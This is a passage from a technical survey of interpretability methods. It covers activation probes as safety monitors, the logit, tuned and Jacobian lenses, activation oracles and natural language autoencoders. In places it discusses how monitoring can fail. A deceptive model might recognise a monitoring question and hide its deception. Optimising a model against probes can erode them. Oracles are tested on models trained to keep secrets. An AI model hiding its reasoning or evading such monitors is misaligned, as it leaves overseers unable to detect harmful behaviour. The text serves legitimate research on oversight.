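| Average weighted by learned relevance ("attention probe") | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest value of a running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest single-token scores, summed over 20 scorers | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest relevance-weighted average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% |

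The ten-token window works because a real attack, unlike an accidental spike, usually produces high scores on several neighbouring tokens. Training on long prompts gave slightly better results but took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the processors' memory.

Anthropic's probe has a further difficulty. It has to judge an answer while the model is still writing, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens to get z(t), then weight each position's contribution to the training loss by

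exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ), summing over all positions s

where τ is a constant that they set to 1. Positions that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so it can give the opening paragraph a low score without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. Each change let fewer attacks through than plain training, and the two together did best.

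### Prompted probes and probes on sparse features

In 2025, Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI tested two ways of improving on a plain linear probe. In one, called prompted probing, the software puts the passage into a new prompt, adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and applies the probe to the activation at the last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token.

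The other approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. OpenAI's autoencoder had 512,000 features, about 64 of them active on a typical token. For each feature, the researchers took the highest value it reached in the passage. They trained the probe on the 1,000 features whose highest values differed most between positive and negative examples. For harassment, a probe using just 10 features was competitive when there was plenty of training data.

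The tests covered harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews, and whether GPT-4o's own answers to obscure factual questions were correct. The baseline was to ask the model directly and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No". Prompted probes were the best of the probes when there were few labelled examples. Plain, prompted and sparse-feature probes could all beat the baseline when there were many, and the margin was largest for the factual answers. GPT-4o's activations apparently held information about whether an answer was correct that its "Yes" or "No" did not convey.

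The researchers also trained on English and tested on other languages, and trained on single messages and tested on conversations. Prompted probes matched or beat plain ones in all four comparisons, while sparse-feature probes sometimes did worse. Combining the two approaches did not improve results substantially. The baseline might have been stronger if the model had been allowed to reason before answering. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks.

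Prompted probing has a disadvantage for audits, however accurate it is. It takes the activation from a second run, in which the model reads the passage to assess it. The activation is therefore evidence of how the model judges the passage, but much weaker evidence of what happened while the model was writing it. Tillman and Mossing also worry that a deceptive model could recognise the monitoring question and hide its deception. A plain probe adds no question and reads the states of the original run.

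### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose that 100 of a million messages are harmful, and that a probe catches 90 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful messages and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,089 alarms are correct. If the operator refused every flagged message, it would refuse about 111 harmless messages for each harmful one it blocked.

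A second stage helps a great deal. Suppose a larger model re-examines the flagged messages, confirms 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The operator can then also lower the probe's threshold, so that it catches 98 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
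| Probe alone | 10,089 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then larger model | 286 | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| Probe with lower threshold, alone | 50,093 | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Probe with lower threshold, then larger model | 1,093 | 93 | 1,000 | 9% |

The system saves compute because the larger model processes only 1 to 5 per cent of the traffic. The larger model can't recover anything the probe missed, so the probe's threshold limits how much harm the system can catch.

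These figures assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. But a message that misleads the probe, such as a student's question about a famous hack, may well mislead the larger model too. If the larger model wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of the flagged harmless messages, the second row of the table would have about 1,000 false alarms instead of 200.

### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic's January 2026 design follows this pattern. A linear probe screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent.

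Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from people who were trying to extract such information. With the threshold set to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Its scores also correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the probe and classifier did better together than either did alone.

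During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those passed on. The complete system needed 3.5 per cent as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in it in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system. The lower rate is encouraging but rests on a single event. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would still produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

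Google DeepMind's design checks only what users send, and it looks for cyberattacks, which are harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those that score above an upper threshold are flagged immediately, and a language model decides the rest.

Used alone, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks, 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42 per cent of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost, missed 8.6, 14 and 21 per cent respectively. On a combined measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, the probe's error was 2.64 per cent and Flash's was 2.04 per cent.

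Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower combined error than either the probe or Flash had alone. But the margins of error overlap, and the researchers found the best settings by trying many on the test data. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but all of these figures come from laboratory tests, not live traffic.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the behaviour of the company's own AI agents in internal use. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human staff. The system also forwards a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag.

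The operator can estimate what the probes miss by checking a random sample of unflagged messages. In the example above, the first probe missed 10 harmful messages among 989,911 unflagged ones. A 5 per cent sample would contain about 49,500 messages, nearly five times as many as the probe flagged, but would have only a 40 per cent chance of including any of the 10. Over 100 million messages, the probe would miss about 1,000 harmful ones at the same rate, and the sample would include about 50 of them, enough for a useful estimate. Sampling is therefore useful for checking the probe over time, though it is unlikely to catch a particular incident.

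### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a property. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information, as with the postcode in the loan example.

Even the claim that the model represents the property needs checking, because the probe may have computed the property itself. An activation usually preserves much of the input, and a powerful enough probe could compute almost anything from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be number 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Only a probe that memorises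 words can succeed at this control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points are therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar in some complicated form. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where information is stored. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

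Critics accept the need for a baseline but dispute the use of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The control task therefore doesn't test the use of context, which accounts for much of the real task's difficulty. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The control task assumes that only the probe can have learned the random tags, which may be false when the language model does part of the task.

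*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how few bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that memorises needs a long description even if it is accurate, so the measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

Researchers now design control tasks around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, with an average AUC advantage of about 0.28 on a Llama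 model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but not every other shortcut. Low selectivity is harder to interpret because, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe relied on irrelevant features.

### When a reading fails on new data

A direction can also appear to have a clear meaning that disappears with different text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons (single numbers in the final layer's activation) in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters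 taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

Other neurons showed the same effect. Annotators looked at sets of ten top sentences for 25 neurons and agreed on a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. But the patterns varied by dataset, with each neuron showing 2.5 different ones on average across four datasets. Directions chosen at random produced patterns just as often as neurons did. The researchers attribute these results to BERT placing similar sentences close together and keeping the datasets in separate regions. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and have something in common. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

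Despite the illusion, Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions along which the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily in more than one dataset. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) takes this as evidence that some directions are meaningful across datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one specific next word are less prone to the illusion, especially when the test sentences come from varied sources, but concedes that a neuron could still respond most strongly in only one kind of text.

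Probes trained on labels are open to the same mistake. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early "truth" probes failed on negated sentences, which suggests they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9 per cent of their performance on new collections of texts, apparently because they relied on language and topic.

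Safety probes show a similar weakness. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. On one test set, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the prompt's text, but on another the advantage was as little as 0.03. An auditor who skips this comparison may credit the model's internal states with information that was obvious from the wording.

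When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information it was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, but new probes trained on those tasks did well. The activations still contained information about correctness but were related to it differently, so retraining could help where labelled examples exist.

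Some probes do work on inputs and models they weren't trained on. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model had mixed up which facts belonged to which person or thing in its prompt. In all six models tested, the probe, without retraining, detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, even when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material. Tsatsos's probes also worked without retraining on later models built from the ones he had trained them on. Auditors could therefore avoid training a new probe for every release, provided they first check the existing one on examples from the new model.

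Probes can also lose accuracy when developers optimise a model against them. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that neither the Google DeepMind nor the Anthropic study addresses this risk.

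## Translating internal states into words

A probe detects only the property someone trained it to detect, but investigators often have a strange output and don't know what to look for. Other methods turn an activation into words. Their output ranges from a ranked list of vocabulary items to several short passages of English, and the methods that can express more can also make more errors.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

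A lens is a fixed mapping from an intermediate activation to words of the model's vocabulary. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described the first, the logit lens, in 2020. It reuses the output matrix W, by which a transformer multiplies its final vector to get the token scores. An activation halfway up has the same length as the final vector, so an investigator can multiply it by W too:

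logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the output matrix. The result is roughly the token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. With the prompt "The opposite of hot is", an investigator could apply the lens to each activation in the fifth column to find the first layer where "cold" is the top token.

The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. This is nearly true of late layers but not of early ones, where the lens often gives nonsense. The tuned lens corrects for the difference by adding a separate map for each layer:

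tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Engineers train the matrix A and the vector b so that the result matches the model's eventual output, but this rewards the map for predicting the answer even when the activation holds an earlier step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way up the model, and that answer displaced Mars. The logit lens found both words in the upper layers, but below 58 per cent it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

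The researchers also found that A changed almost nothing in early layers. The tuned lens's better predictions there came from b, which is the same for every activation, so they reflected very little of the activation the lens was supposed to describe.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third lens, which describes an activation by its average effect on what the model outputs later. Suppose someone adds 0.01 to the fifth number in an activation, and the ninth number of the final vector rises by 0.02. The ratio is 2. A Jacobian is a table of all such ratios, for infinitesimally small changes. To build and use the lens, an engineer does the following:

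1. Run a set of ordinary texts through the model. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens.
2. For each layer l, compute the ratios between the activation at every position t and the final vector at the same position and all later ones.
3. Average them to get one matrix per layer: J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all texts and all t′ ≥ t.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by this matrix and continue as with the logit lens: softmax(W · norm(J(l)h)).

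If J(l) left every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, explains why the method might work. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it immediately retrieves facts such as "basketball", before it has a use for them. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but fairly likely to come up later, so a lens that takes later positions into account has a better chance of finding it. The reviewer also suggests why small changes work better than trained predictions. A small change does not set off further inferences, whereas a map trained to predict the output also picks up whatever the model will later infer.

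Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It outperformed the other lenses even when built from only ten texts. The reviewer reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 texts. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much smaller model from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large commercial models and do not know how their results depend on size.

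The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and some readings in later layers also make no sense to a human reader.

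The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. A reader who commented on the review reported a test that fits this view. The reader used the lens to detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies in the transcript, but this lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

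### What a model can report and what it cannot

The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these directions were typically active at any one position in the middle layers. Together they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations, but largely determined what the model could state in words.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into a part made from a few lens directions, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately with the matching part for another item, scaling the changes to the same size. Swapping the smaller part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the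 remainder.

Other processing continued without these directions. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, so its appearance did not show that the model was using it.

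In another experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters and broke its own lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but did not change where the model broke its lines.

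Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the human brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences. They also warn that a harmful behaviour could become as automatic as breaking a line of text, and the lens might then miss it. The boundary of the set is uncertain, because a concept without a single-token name could fall outside it even if the model can describe it in a sentence.

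### LatentQA and activation oracles

A lens produces separate words rather than sentences. In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, in which a language model receives activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks, hoping they could then answer almost any question.

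An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under investigation. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the software adds an activation v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ means the length of h. The remaining layers then process the result like any other text.

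The main difficulty is finding examples to train on, because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues used questions that the original text could answer:

- **Hidden instructions.** In the data from LatentQA, a system prompt told an assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle received activations from the conversation and answered questions about the assistant's behaviour.
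- **Yes-or-no questions.** The researchers adapted seven existing datasets, with questions about matters such as a text's sentiment or whether a statement was true.
- **Missing text.** The oracle received up to 20 consecutive activations and predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply examples of this kind.

The full set had about a million examples. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one GPU.

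Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent. The oracles had never received activations from models with this kind of additional training, and the secret words were not in the text, so the results show that the oracles can generalise, although they still failed to name the secret word in about four cases out of five.

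*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) compared several methods under the same conditions. Each method received the activation at the last token of a text up to 64 tokens long. It then answered one question about the text's general meaning and one about a detail, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
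| Patchscopes (puts the activation into an untrained copy's prompt) | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| AVPO (reconstructs the text first) | 0.624 | 0.638 |

Training clearly helps, though LatentQA scored slightly higher than the newer oracles in this test. AVPO, Zhao and colleagues' own method, uses one model to reconstruct the original text from the activation and another to answer questions using only the reconstruction. An investigator can check whether a mistake was already in the reconstruction. AVPO's lead may be exaggerated, because the model that graded the test also supplied the rewards during training. In the versions shown in the table, 30 to 37 per cent of the reconstructions were at least half repeated phrases.

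All of these scores measure how well a method recovers text that an investigator would usually have anyway. They don't establish how accurately the method answers questions about a model's unstated reasoning.

A question can also prompt a false answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles at Anthropic for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and found that simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10 per cent. When asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

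### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts a description as good if a second model can use it to rebuild the original activation, so the NLA needs neither a question nor a correct description to learn from. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

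An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under investigation:

- **The activation verbalizer (AV)** has a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The software inserts the activation h in place of one token's starting vector, and the verbalizer writes an explanation z, usually in four or five short passages.
- **The activation reconstructor (AR)** has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the explanation, and a simple learned map converts its last activation into an estimate, AR(z).

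Training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate. The researchers first scale all activations to length 1.

An unmodified copy of the model is a poor verbalizer because it has never received an activation from a higher layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a model would most need to predict what comes next. These lists are mostly summaries of the text. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

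The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns every explanation into an estimate.
3. Each explanation earns a reward based on −‖h − AR(z)‖², so a smaller error gives a higher reward. The software adjusts the verbalizer accordingly, with a penalty for moving too far from the style it had after the warm start.
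4. The software also adjusts the reconstructor by ordinary regression to bring its estimates closer to the original activations.

The reward does not require an explanation to be true or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstructions continued to improve.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

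FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than answering h̄ every time.

Suppose there are four activations of only two numbers each:

| Activation h | Reconstruction AR(z) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 |
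| (−1, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | 0.6² + 0² = 0.36 |
| (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 |

The average error is 1.16 / 4 = 0.29. The average activation is (0, 0), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.29/1 = 0.71.

In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, leaving 20 to 40 per cent of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part could matter a great deal, because Gurnee and colleagues found that less than a tenth of the variation can determine what a model reports.

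NLAs also require a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. A trained verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining one activation at each position of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every position in transcripts much longer than that, so investigators have to choose which positions to read.

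### How often the explanations are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. They ran five tests with known answers on NLAs for three Claude models. Scores generally rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer was passing information to the reconstructor in a hidden code. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor seemed to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

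The explanations nevertheless contained many confabulations, or specific but false statements. For a prompt containing the opening line of a rhyming couplet, the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The same explanations also pointed to a planned rhyme, which the researchers confirmed by an intervention. For another prompt, about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

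The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations and check them against the original text. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. False claims were usually still related to the text's subject. The chronicle, for example, belonged to the Korean dynasty under discussion.

Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated a claim from the final one. They now give more weight to repeated claims. But repetition is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because activations at neighbouring positions have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all.

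The reconstructor might also help check an explanation's claims, because deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims, and the share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

All this evidence concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which the text can't confirm. Anthropic acknowledges that confabulation could affect these claims too. When its researchers use NLAs, including in pre-release audits, they look for themes in the explanations and try to confirm findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

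### An autoencoder trained on false statements

If good reconstruction required true explanations, an NLA that started with false ones should either learn to produce true ones or reconstruct badly. Researchers tested this in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's published code. They asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. In summarizing an advertisement for a Latin American textile art workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

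The researchers compared the result with a normally trained NLA. They ran both on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

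The NLA that started with false summaries ended up reconstructing almost as well as the normal NLA, but 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but also made its claims less truthful.

Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. In another version of the experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and this sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning. Training may not remove a false statement that varies with the text, because the reconstructor can learn which texts it goes with. If the verbalizer always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about textile art, that phrase is as useful for reconstruction as a true description.

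Another, less troubling explanation is that Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when told to make everything up, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor uses. The researchers trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which dealt with the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

The study has important limits. It covers one small, fairly old model and trained on 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic used 100,000 for its own version for that model. Its normal NLA was unusually inaccurate. The researchers give equivalent figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA of 64 per cent for claims about themes, 28 per cent for names and 24 per cent for details, so the problem could be less severe in larger models. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, which supports the study's main point that a high FVE is not evidence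 of truthful explanations.

### Responses and attempts at a remedy

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point as a matter of principle. A successful reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the explanation is a true description of it. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to find the right book even though the mark doesn't describe what is in it.

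*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines 1,517 claims from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It measures how much the reconstruction worsens when a claim is reversed, and describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on false wording. Some of this wording, which the paper calls a private code, works only with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer. These cases are compatible with the paraphrasing tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because a false claim can still help the reconstruction after being reworded or translated into French.

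An explanation that contains false claims can still be useful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a monitor can use an explanation to pick the right account of an activation from several alternatives. The monitor can succeed even when many claims are false, as long as the claims that distinguish the right account from the others are true. This helps an investigator who has a few specific hypotheses more than one who has none.

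*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing (November 2026), is the closest thing to a reply from the method's developers, who include Mossing. Working with Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing did not rely on reconstruction alone to make explanations truthful. After 500 rounds of normal training, they added 50 in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could show to be false. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When these rewards were used from the beginning, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The language model could check only claims about the text, so it is uncertain whether claims about Qwen3-8B's reasoning also became more accurate.

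Bazzani and Mossing also found good evidence that NLAs can bring out information a model has but does not readily state. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen3-8B did better when given NLA explanations of a few activations than when given the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

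Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds of training. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the scores for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model solved a mathematics problem later fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces some information useful to auditors with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

One of their tests resembled the question in the loan example. Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that had a misleading mark beside one option, and the researchers used NLA explanations to judge whether the mark had caused the error. They checked these judgments by removing the mark and seeing whether the answer changed. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what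 a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite an earlier study in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did.

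## Reconstructing the sequence of states behind a response

A probe, a lens or a natural language autoencoder describes one activation at a time. To follow a whole response, an investigator also needs to know which state the system was in at each step and which input caused each change. Researchers worked on this problem for small recurrent networks in the 1990s, and many attempts to solve it for language models use similar procedures.

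### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a single state vector, which it updates at every step:

h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1))

Here x(t+1) is the next symbol and g is the function the network has learned. The vector h contains everything the network carries forward, so the list of vectors is a complete but unlabelled record of the run. Extraction replaces this list with a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol.

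Suppose a network has learned to accept strings that contain an even number of 1s. The automaton needs only two states:

| Current state | Next state after "0" | Next state after "1" | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | accept |
| B | B | A | reject |

If the network starts in state A, the string 1011 takes it through the sequence A, B, B, A, B, so it rejects the string. The table also shows that every change of state came from a 1.

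In 1996, Omlin and Giles published a way to build such tables. Their method divides the range of each number in the state vector into q equal intervals, which splits the space of possible vectors into cells. The software starts from the network's initial vector, feeds in each possible symbol and records which cell each resulting vector falls in. It then repeats this from every new cell, using one vector to represent the whole cell, until it finds no new cells.

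Dividing each number in a vector of n numbers into q intervals produces qⁿ cells. Omlin and Giles worked with 8 numbers, which gives 256 cells if q is 2, but 50 numbers give more than a quadrillion. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav ran the method for 1,000 seconds on each of their larger networks. It never completed an automaton, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

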